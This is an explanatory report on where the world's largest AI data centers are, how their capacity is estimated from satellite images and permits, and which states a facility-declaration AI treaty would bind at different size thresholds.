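# Where the largest AI clusters are, and which states an AI treaty based on declared facilities would bind

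## Facility declarations and why they fall unevenly on states

A proposed facility-based AI treaty would require each member state to report the large AI data centers on its territory to an international body and let inspectors visit them. These duties apply to physical sites, while other proposals regulate the work done there. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, favors a rule on AI development above a set amount of computation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, describes a scheme in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model.

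No facility-based AI treaty is in force. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, but describes its aim as keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026, with no date of entry into force. States do conclude other agreements on AI, such as the one China Daily reported in July 2026 in *Agreement on global AI organization signed*. Researchers have drafted treaties that would require states to declare their data centers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, published a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the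 Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has at least fourteen articles, with commentary, and they concede that the political will to adopt them does not yet exist.

### AI data centers and how to measure them

Epoch AI, a research organization that maps these sites from satellite images and public records, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run chips specialized for AI. "Nearby" usually means within 10 kilometers. A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. The buildings of a data center are not always networked this way, so one data center can hold one cluster or several.

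Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters again and again against data, and for the strongest models this takes so much arithmetic that it requires large clusters. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24. Ten thousand such chips could perform 10^24 operations in a little over a day if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. They can come close to that only if they exchange data very quickly, which favors putting them in one place. By the UN Scientific Advisory Board's figures, the computation behind the leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, which compounds to about a millionfold increase.

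Running a trained model for users, called inference, puts less demand on the links between chips than training does, but it still takes many chips when millions of people use the model at once. The same data centers handle both training and inference. At full size, the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

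The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a site's computing capacity. One H100e is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, where each number takes up 16 binary digits. The draft treaty compares chips by their 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses their 8-bit speed, which for an H100 is twice as high. An H100 counts as one H100e under both methods, but a chip that matches it at 16 bits and is no faster at 8 bits counts as one H100e under the draft and half of one in Epoch AI's data.

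IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts, that servers, network equipment and storage need, excluding cooling. Total facility power is higher: by default, Epoch AI estimates it by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for others. A treaty that refers to "100 megawatts" therefore has to specify which of the two it means.

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100 chips (H100e). Sites can rank differently by power and by computing capacity because they use different chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site has more IT power than Abilene (1,037 megawatts against 824) but less computing capacity (818,000 H100e against 1,019,000).

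### Why drafters regulate sites

Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing hardware is physical, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that outsiders can therefore detect, count and withhold it. Large data centers are easier still to regulate because they are expensive, hard to move and partly outdoors. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or close to $4 billion for a 100-megawatt site. Trucks can carry away the chips, but the halls, cooling plant and grid connection are impractical to move. In satellite images, the combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse.

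Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues judge that sites above 100,000 H100 equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and they expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends monitoring both data centers and chips, with more reliance on chips. It argues that better methods of distributed training will let many data centers act as one, so a large project could hide in several modest buildings. It also notes that secret sites may be hard to find, whereas only a few companies make the chips. This is a good argument against a treaty that monitors only buildings. It is a weaker argument for leaving sites out, since a record of chips has to show where each chip is, and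 the state where it is located must let inspectors in.

### From threshold to response

A facility-based treaty begins with a declaration threshold, the size above which a state must declare a site. Drafters can express it in H100e, megawatts or another measure. The 2025 draft sets it at 16 H100e, low enough that almost any professional cluster exceeds it.

Each state then identifies the sites on its territory that are above the threshold and files a facility declaration for each, which is a formal report to the treaty body of the site's location and contents. Under the 2025 draft, states would submit these declarations as a national register within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days. Because private companies own most of the data centers, a government needs a domestic law that obliges them to report to it. The United States passed such a law in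 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arms control agreements have long relied on declarations. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their capital ships under the Washington treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1991 to share the coordinates of their strategic arms.

Inspectors next check the register against the actual sites. In the simplest version, which Scher and Thiergart think states could start immediately, they visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. For sites a state may have left out, treaties provide for challenge inspections, which a state can request if it suspects another of a violation. In the 2025 draft, the treaty's governing council must approve the request, and the host then has 24 hours to give access.

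States may hesitate to accuse one another of violations. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for anomalies in computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, on the grounds that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building special verification hardware and installing it on site.

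The last step is the response to a suspected violation, which usually starts with questions. Under the 2025 draft, a state that receives a complaint has five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also authorizes sabotage and military strikes against AI hardware as a last resort, because its purpose is to stop the development of superintelligence anywhere. A treaty aimed only at transparency would have little need for such measures.

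### Equal obligation and equal burden

Most of this work repeats for every site, since each data center needs its own declaration and updates and must be opened to inspectors. The same clause can therefore burden the states that sign it very differently.

A treaty can give every party the same duty and still burden some parties more than others. Some treaties openly assign different duties, as the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons does for states with and without nuclear weapons. The declaration article of the 2025 AI draft begins "Each Party", so the duty is the same for all, but the burden of meeting it depends on which facilities a party has on its territory.

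In a hypothetical treaty among three states, Arden, Belmar and Corvo, each party must declare every AI data center on its territory with at least 50 megawatts of IT power and admit inspectors to each declared site twice a year. Arden has forty such sites, so it files forty declarations and receives eighty inspections a year. Belmar has five, so it files five declarations and receives ten inspections. Corvo has none and sends a letter saying so. If the sites average 100 megawatts, then by Epoch AI's cost estimate Arden opens about $152 billion worth of data centers to foreign inspectors, and Belmar about $19 billion.

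Corvo must still declare any large data center it builds later, and it may have to accept a challenge inspection in the meantime. For now, though, it gives up almost nothing and gets information about Arden's industry.

Arden's neighbors could reasonably call its larger total burden fair, since the burden per site is the same and Arden also has the most computing power to answer for. Arden might still not sign, because its government will compare that total burden with having no treaty. The number of sites also doesn't capture the whole burden. Arden can spread the cost of a specialized inspection office over forty sites, while Belmar needs much the same office for five, and those five may be its whole AI industry.

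Ownership complicates the count because a data center's host state, where it stands, may differ from its owner state, the home state of the company that owns the chips inside. Epoch AI records the two separately for each site, and notes that the owner of the chips does not necessarily own or operate the facility. Suppose a company from Arden owns the chips in four of Belmar's five data centers. Belmar, as host, must declare them and let the inspectors in, but much of what the inspectors see belongs to Arden's company. Arden is then answerable as host for forty of the forty-five sites but has a commercial stake in forty-four.

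A small change of wording can also affect which states have to declare facilities. If the negotiators raise the threshold above the size of Belmar's data centers, only Arden has anything to declare.

Most of the known capacity is in the United States, China comes second, and most states have no site of this size, much as in the invented example. Specialists in verification tend to welcome this concentration. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that a system based on computing hardware needs the agreement of fewer players, and Scher and Thiergart expect centralized computing power to reduce the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Concentration is less welcome to negotiators, because the few governments that make the treaty worth having would carry nearly all of its burden, and if any of the largest refused, much of the world's capacity would be outside it. It therefore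 matters which states such a treaty would mainly bind, and how that affects which of them want it.

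## Where the largest AI clusters are and how well this is known

No international body collects declarations of AI data centers, so anyone working out which states a treaty would bind has to rely on outside estimates. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, whose database held 99 sites with a total of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in late November 2026. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated that it had located 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Its estimates for individual large sites are fairly good, but the split between countries is much less certain because it depends on where the remaining capacity is.

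### From a news story to a capacity estimate

Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. The New York Times, for example, alerted Epoch's researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. They knew only that these were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the area, found a large stretch of recently cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio.

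In the United States, researchers then turn to local permits. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and because these pollute the air, a developer normally needs an air quality permit for them. The permit file lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Developers often size the generators to carry the whole site at its peak, so their total capacity gives a first estimate of the site's power. This estimate has become less reliable because the largest new sites increasingly have much less backup than they would need at peak. Outside the United States, rules on publishing permits differ widely, and where none are online, researchers can learn little about the plans for a site until construction begins.

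The main estimate usually comes from cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the amount of heat a building can shed shows roughly how much power its hardware can draw. In sharp satellite images, with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, researchers can see what kind of cooling units a site has, count them, and count the fans on each. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and uses it to predict a unit's capacity from its type, its fans and the floor space it takes up. The IT power then follows from a short formula:

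IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Dividing by the overhead removes the heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building listed a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

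The last step converts megawatts into H100e. For a few sites, the number and type of chips are public. For most, Epoch AI infers the likely type from estimates of what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. The site's H100e is the number of chips multiplied by the 8-bit speed of each, divided by the speed of one H100, 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second.

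The number of chips at a site can be estimated from its power capacity. For example, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out computing capacity, leases a building in southern Norway where the landlord had announced a 42-megawatt facility. Globaia (2026), which charts the data center build-out online, published a site-by-site copy of Epoch AI's data in September. It lists 20,096 of Nvidia's B200 chips for the Norwegian building, or one for every 2.09 kilowatts. A B200 is about 2.53 times as fast as an H100 at 8 bits, so the building counts as 50,773 H100e. This assumes that CoreWeave leases all 42 megawatts and uses them all for B200s.

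A finished building can stand empty for months, so the researchers also look for signs that it is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks a site in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia building by building. It counts Building 5 as operational in August 2026 because construction had ended and the cooling fans left colored blurs in the satellite image. Satellites can record each color at a slightly different moment, which blurs the colors of a turning blade. Other signs include water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. At Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, snow lay in some of the fan openings in December 2025. Warm air would have melted it, so those units were probably off and the ones without snow were probably on.

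### How large the errors are

Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Horinger, which it puts at 170 megawatts, that gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts. Where the researchers could compare the cooling model with another estimate, the model's result was between 77% and 118% of that estimate. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the model could be wrong by a factor of two, but there is no known case of an error that large.

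Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. The best protection against such errors is to use several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates that ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, counting cooling and other overheads, and it settled on 147.

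The factor of 1.4 applies only to power. Guesses about the chips add another error, which has been larger for Chinese sites. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed Zhangbei at about 130,000 H100e. By September, Globaia's copy of the list gave 32,000, because the estimate was now based on 213,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips, a slowed-down model for the Chinese market. The estimate for Horinger fell from 117,000 H100e in September to 81,000 in November, mostly because the researchers no longer counted one of its buildings as operational. A treaty body that set its threshold in H100e and relied on satellites would have had to revise both entries within half a year.

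### The map in late November 2026

According to Epoch AI, the five largest sites by computing capacity were all in the United States: Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e), Stargate Abilene (1,019,000), New Carlisle in Indiana (818,000), Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (770,000) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia (769,000). Together they had about 4.85 million H100e. Texas had the most sites of any American state, with 15, followed by Ohio and Virginia with seven each and Nebraska and Iowa with four each.

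China's largest sites in the database are much smaller. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, at 123,000 H100e and 221 megawatts, and lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner and user of its chips. Horinger has 81,000 H100e, which was 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarized the Horinger report on November 6. By the end of the month, growth at Colossus 2 had reduced that share to 5.5%.

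Malaysia stands out among the other host states because its DayOne Nusajaya site, in the state of Johor, had about 280,000 H100e in April 2026, more than any tracked site in China. Epoch AI reported that the site ranked fifth in the world by IT power, at 473 megawatts, in a slightly earlier edition of the November map, which had 96 sites. The main tracked site in the Gulf is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which had no working capacity in the June table and was due to open its first part in December. Europe has several sites of moderate size.

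The table gives the most recent site-by-site estimates. They do not add up to national totals because the table omits other sites in some of these countries, such as DayOne Kempas in Malaysia and a Huawei campus at Wuhu in China.

| Host state | Sites | Capacity (H100e) | Date of estimate | Projected capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five largest sites | 4,851,000 | November 2026 | 3,700,000 at Meta Hyperion alone (January 2028) |
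| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya | 280,000 | April 2026 | 490,000 (October 2026) |
| China | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Huawei Horinger, Alibaba Zhangbei | 236,000 | September to November 2026 | 561,000 (early 2028) |
| United Kingdom | Google Waltham Cross | 124,000 | April 2026 | No growth projected |
| Indonesia | Oracle Batam | 84,000 | May 2026 | No growth projected |
| Norway | CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | April 2026 | No growth projected |
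| Australia | Southgate Melbourne | 46,000 | August 2026 | No growth projected |
| Portugal | Start Campus Sines | 32,000 | April 2026 | 470,000 (September 2027) |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | 0 | June 2026 | 250,000 (December 2026), 2,000,000 (January 2028) |

The sites outside the United States in this table total about 1.31 million H100e, less than Colossus 2 alone, even with Nusajaya and Stargate UAE counted at their projected end-of-2026 levels. American companies own several of these sites, including those in Britain, Norway and Indonesia.

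Some of the smaller figures are conservative estimates. For the Melbourne site, the database counts only the 18,400 announced chips, although satellite images show more cooling than those chips would need. An inspector might find more chips there.

The list of the largest sites also goes out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle as the site with the most IT power on November 6, with 1,037 megawatts compared with 946 for Colossus 2. Colossus 2 reached 1,246 megawatts later that month.

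### Reports of gigawatt sites in China

Press reports in 2026 described two Chinese projects that would be far larger than Horinger. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) described a July rise in the share price of Z.ai, the AI developer formerly called Zhipu, amid reports that the company had completed a one-gigawatt computing center with only Chinese chips. A working site of that size would have roughly as much power as New Carlisle.

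The coverage of Z.ai's data center goes back to a single Bloomberg story, which The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre* attributes to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Next Web also reports that Z.ai had started to operate only part of the site. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, adds that the company was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. If those were Huawei's 910C chips, which are each equivalent to about 0.76 H100e in Epoch AI's data, a cluster of 10,000 would be equivalent to about 7,600 H100e. Several such clusters would be a small fraction of what a gigawatt can support.

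The finished site would have between 480,000 and 560,000 H100e if it had a full gigawatt of IT power and the same computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger or Ulanqab. That would be about four times the capacity of the largest Chinese site in the table, but still less than Fairwater Atlanta's. If the reported gigawatt includes cooling, the capacity would be lower.

The other project belongs to DeepSeek. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports, citing Bloomberg, that a site of roughly one gigawatt at Ulanqab could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek had not confirmed the plan. In September, TechNode (2026) reported, also citing Bloomberg, that the company planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips there for inference. These would fill only part of the facility, and the schedule depends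 on how many chips Huawei can make.

Epoch AI projects that a building at Horinger will add 37,000 H100e using about 76,000 of the same chips. By that rough conversion, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would equal a little under 80,000 H100e, about as much as Horinger has today.

The reports suggest that open sources may miss large Chinese projects until construction is well under way, and that by 2028 China could have several sites with a few hundred thousand H100e each. They don't show that China already has a data center on the scale of the largest American ones.

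### What the projections say about 2028

The five largest sites by planned IT power are again all American. Fairwater Wisconsin is the largest at 2,263 megawatts, followed by New Carlisle (1,925), Stargate New Mexico (1,750), Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (1,632) and Colossus 2 (1,531). Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach its full size in 2027 and the others in 2028.

Stargate UAE is the tracked site abroad most likely to join them. In the June table, it is projected to reach 2.0 million H100e in January 2028. That would put it level with Google's Goodnight site in Texas and behind only Hyperion (3.7 million) and QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa (3.5 million). The projections for Chinese sites are smaller, with VNET's Ulanqab campus due to grow to 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027 and Horinger to 141,000 in early 2028. VNET also plans three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036. Epoch AI expects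 Huawei's chip output to remain far below Nvidia's in 2028.

Globaia's copy shows the total capacity of the 86 sites that the database held in September rising from 13.9 million H100e that month to about 52 million in January 2028 and 64 million a year later. Stargate UAE would have about 4% of the January 2028 total, and the three Chinese sites in the table about 1%. The curve is nearly flat after the end of 2028 because the database includes a planned site only if construction has started.

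Projections made in June for the following months were only partly accurate. Abilene was projected to reach 1.0 million H100e by November 1 and had done so by the end of that month. Prometheus was projected to reach 1.0 million by October 1 but had 770,000 in late November. QTS Cedar Rapids was projected to open in mid-November with 990,000, enough to make it the third-largest site in the world, but it was not among the top five. If dates five months ahead slip like this, the projections for 2028 are best read as showing the order in which states will gain large sites, with some doubt about the year.

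Announced plans are an even less reliable guide. In May 2025 an older Epoch AI dataset listed planned clusters of a million H100e or more in South Korea, India, France, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Many of the estimates were rough conversions from stated power capacity, and the full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi was listed at 20 million H100e. A year later, the Abu Dhabi project was the only one of these plans in the site-by-site table. Negotiators who based a treaty on the 2025 announcements would have expected many more states to have clusters to declare than have them so far.

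### The 75% and 15% shares

The most common figures for national shares of AI supercomputer performance are 75% for the United States and 15% for China. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time. To calculate the national shares, the researchers added up the performance of 470 systems by country, including some that began operating before 2019.

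People who repeat the result often leave out two qualifications. The shares describe only the dataset, which Pilz and colleagues estimated held 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, and they predate the opening of most sites in the table above. Even Epoch AI presented them in May 2025 as shares of "global GPU cluster performance". It has since retired the dataset and refers readers to the newer one on data centers.

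A partial dataset gives a range for a country's share of world capacity. Let *c* be the dataset's coverage, the fraction of world capacity it includes, and let *s* be the country's share of that capacity. The country then has at least *cs* of the world total. It might have none or all of the remaining 1 − *c*, so its true share lies between *cs* and *cs* + (1 − *c*).

With 15% coverage and an observed share of 75%, the true share could be as low as 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%, and as high as 11% plus the missing 85%, or about 96%. For China's observed share of 15%, the same calculation gives a range from 2% to 87%. Higher coverage narrows the range, as the table shows for an observed share of 75%.

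| Coverage | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (2025 dataset) | 11% | 96% |
| 30% (low end for December 2026) | 23% | 93% |
| 46% (central estimate for December 2026) | 35% | 89% |
| 79% (high end for December 2026) | 59% | 80% |

The 75% in the lower three rows is an assumption, since the shares in the newer database may differ from those of 2025. A 75% share of the capacity in a dataset guarantees a majority of the world's capacity only if the dataset covers more than two thirds of the world's capacity.

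These limits are extreme cases. The lower one assumes that every chip the researchers missed is outside the United States, which is hard to believe. With the 2025 figures, the United States has more than half of the world total if it hosts at least 46% of the capacity the researchers did not locate. With today's central estimate for coverage and the same US share of located capacity, 29% would be enough.

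The claim therefore depends on the missing sites being spread among countries in about the same way as the known ones. Pilz and colleagues believed the sample was broadly representative, but warned that the shares could change dramatically as the industry grew.

### Evidence for and against a representative sample

Chip sales are the best independent check, because they include chips that no one has located. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that a database of sales put the world's capacity above 15 million H100e in January 2026. Huawei is China's largest domestic source. SemiAnalysis, a research company that follows the chip industry, estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. If all the chips from both years had been 910Cs, they would have amounted to about one million H100e, or 7% of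 the world total. Many were an older, slower model, so the real figure was lower.

A Chinese share of 15% would have meant about 2.25 million H100e at that date. More than half of that would have had to come from Nvidia, other makers or older stock, which is possible, since Zhangbei alone has an estimated 213,000 H20s. A share near 87% is not plausible, because it would have required 13 million H100e, about 12 million of them from sources other than Huawei's shipments in those two years. Chip sales therefore make a Chinese majority very unlikely, but the share could still be some way above or below 15%.

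Data on who owns the chips also support this. The large American technology companies own much of the world's stock, and Pilz and colleagues attribute the American share to these companies' dominance. But ownership is only indirect evidence of where the chips are, because an American company can put its chips in Johor or Norway, and Malaysia or Norway then has to declare them.

Some gaps in the 2025 dataset lowered the United States' apparent share rather than raising it. Google says little publicly about where it installs the chips it designs for itself, so the dataset included few of them, and most of the Google sites found since are American. Coverage was also better for the largest systems than for the dataset overall. The researchers identified about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs.

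The Chinese data are the weakest part. Epoch AI removed the names of Chinese clusters and links to sources from the public version of the GPU cluster dataset to protect those sources. It also rounded the figures to one significant digit, so a cluster of 14,000 chips would appear as 10,000. Epoch AI keeps the exact figures, so the rounding need not have affected the published share, but outsiders can't check the Chinese part of it. Pilz and colleagues thought Chinese owners might have become more secretive, although they found no effect on their coverage.

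The newer database names its Chinese sites, but only three of its 86 sites in September were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources. Researchers have fewer permits to read for China, and satellite images are less informative because Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, while American ones are in the open.

Epoch AI's rules for including a site also differ by country. It generally includes an American data center only if its planned IT power is about 100 megawatts or more, but accepts smaller ones elsewhere to balance its geographic coverage. This raises the foreign share of listed sites, while the difficulty of finding sites abroad lowers it. No one has measured which effect is larger, so counting the database's sites by country is a poor way to estimate each country's actual share.

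### Newer estimates

Coverage has improved a lot since 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November 2025, covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100e. By September 2026 the hub covered 86 sites, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 44%. Another 13 sites added by late November raised coverage by only about two points, presumably because the world's stock of chips was also growing.

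Such coverage figures are estimates because the total is drawn from financial reports and analysts' figures. In January 2026, the total included only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Including chips from other Chinese makers would raise the total and lower the coverage figure, and most of the added capacity would probably be in China.

The newer data give a firmer minimum for the US share of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 sites listed in late November had the same capacity per megawatt as the 86 listed in September, they held about 16.5 million H100e. If the list covered 46% of the world's capacity, the world total was about 36 million H100e, and the five largest American sites held about 13% of it. Across the confidence interval for coverage, their share ranges from 9% to 23%. These five sites thus give about as high a minimum as the entire 2025 dataset did,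 without counting the dozens of other American sites on the list.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, puts the continent's current share of world capacity at about 5%. That would be about 1.8 million of the world's 36 million H100e, while the British, Norwegian and Portuguese sites in the table have about 207,000 in total. If the 5% is about right, most of Europe's capacity is at sites that the table leaves out, and some of it is probably in buildings too small for researchers to notice.

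Small sites are the main gap in public data everywhere. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity. This gap would matter less for a treaty that applied only to very large sites. For those sites, the available evidence supports a clear ranking, with the United States far ahead. Malaysia and China are the most prominent of the other countries today, and the United Arab Emirates is likely to pass both if Stargate UAE stays on schedule. A lower size threshold would make the list of declaring states depend more on data centers that no public dataset has located.

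## How the declaration threshold decides which states are bound

If a treaty required states to declare AI data centers above one million H100e, only the United States would have a known site to declare. At 100,000 H100e, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and China would also have one, and at 10,000, at least eight states would. Negotiators can therefore change which states have to declare sites by changing the threshold, and sometimes just by changing the unit it is measured in.

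### The thresholds in existing proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. Four focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The other four are the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025).

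Some of the proposals' limits apply to hardware speed, in operations per second. These can serve as declaration thresholds, because a site's maximum speed depends only on its chips. One H100e is about 10^15 operations per second, so a limit of 10^17 operations per second is about 100 H100e. Other limits apply to the total operations in a training run. Most of the proposals have a lower level that triggers monitoring or a license and a higher level that triggers a ban.

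| Proposal | Hardware: monitoring or license | Hardware: ban | Training run: monitoring or license | Training run: ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft treaty | More than 16 H100e | None | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^17 per second (100 H100e) | 10^19 per second (10,000 H100e) | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^18 per second (1,000 H100e) | 10^20 per second (100,000 H100e) | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
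| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | None | None | 10^25 operations |

The conversion assumes 16-bit operations. If a treaty counted 8-bit operations, half as many H100s would reach each limit.

The thresholds for monitoring or a license are all far below the size of the sites on public maps. The smallest site in Globaia's September copy of Epoch AI's data, an xAI cluster in Atlanta, has about 11,500 H100e, more than eleven times the highest threshold. Public data therefore cannot provide a full list of the states that any of these proposals would bind.

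The 2025 draft allows concentrations of more than 16 H100e only in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and seven of Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits on training because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce dangerous capabilities, and they consider setting a limit too high much worse than setting it too low. Their ban on training starts slightly below the scale of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

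A low limit on training calls for a low limit on hardware, because a small site can perform a large training run if it has enough time:

time needed = operations in the training run ÷ operations per second

At full speed, a site just below the licensing level in *Keep the Future Human* could perform 10^25 operations in 116 days. A run of that size requires a license. A site just below the level in *A Narrow Path* would need more than three years for the same run. Lowering the hardware threshold lengthens these times, but it also means that more sites must be declared and more states are bound.

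The bans would be much harsher than a duty to declare, because governments would have to close or shrink the sites they cover. If the hardware ban in *Keep the Future Human* applied to whole sites, it would rule out at least 42 operating American data centers, along with sites in Malaysia, Britain and China. The ban in *A Narrow Path* would rule out sites in at least eight states. Anyone who borrows a threshold from these proposals for a declaration treaty should check whether it triggers the ban or the duty to declare.

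### Which states have a site above each threshold

The next table uses higher thresholds, for which public estimates exist. It combines Epoch AI's late-November figures for the largest sites with Globaia's September copy for the rest, and includes only sites the researchers believed were operating.

| Threshold (H100e) | States with a known operating site above it | Known sites above it |
|---|---|---|
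| 1,000,000 | United States | 2 |
| 500,000 | United States, probably Malaysia | At least 7 in the United States, probably 1 in Malaysia |
| 100,000 | United States, Malaysia, United Kingdom, China | At least 42 in the United States, at least 1 in each of the others |
| 10,000 | The same four, plus Indonesia, Norway, Australia and Portugal | At least 1 in each of the eight |
| 16 | At least the same eight | No public count |

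The United States appears in every row, so it would have sites to declare at any of these thresholds, though the number would vary. Whether any other state has sites to declare depends on the threshold.

Only the first row is likely to be complete, because sites of that size are hard to hide. The other rows are minimums. Malaysia's place in the second row depends on DayOne Nusajaya, which had about 282,000 H100e in six buildings in April, with four more buildings due in October. An earlier projection put the finished site at 490,000 H100e, just short of the threshold, but the September data put it at 584,000. Epoch AI's November figure of 473 megawatts matches the September data for all ten buildings, so the four new buildings have probably opened.

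Britain and China exceed the third row's threshold of 100,000 H100e by only about a quarter. Google's site at Waltham Cross has about 124,000 H100e, and VNET's campus at Ulanqab has about 123,000. Epoch AI recently cut its estimate for another Chinese site, Huawei Horinger, by 31%. The same percentage cut at Ulanqab would lower its estimate to about 85,000 and leave China with no known site above the threshold. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty around the United States and China, but at this threshold inspectors might have nothing to inspect in China.

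Lowering the threshold from 100,000 to 10,000 H100e adds Indonesia, Norway, Australia and Portugal, doubling the number of states on the list to eight. These four states add little to the known capacity covered. Their largest known sites total about 213,000 H100e, a seventh of what Colossus 2 has. The true number of states above 10,000 is almost certainly higher than eight, because public data leave out most small sites.

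Estimates of all the world's data centers give a rough idea of how many sites a low threshold could cover. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) puts the number above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, with 70% confidence, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at between 10,000 and 30,000. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as enough for about 10,000 H100s and 0.1 megawatts as enough for about 100, the licensing level in *A Narrow Path*. The number of sites above 1,000 H100e, the level in *Keep the Future Human*, would be between these two estimates.

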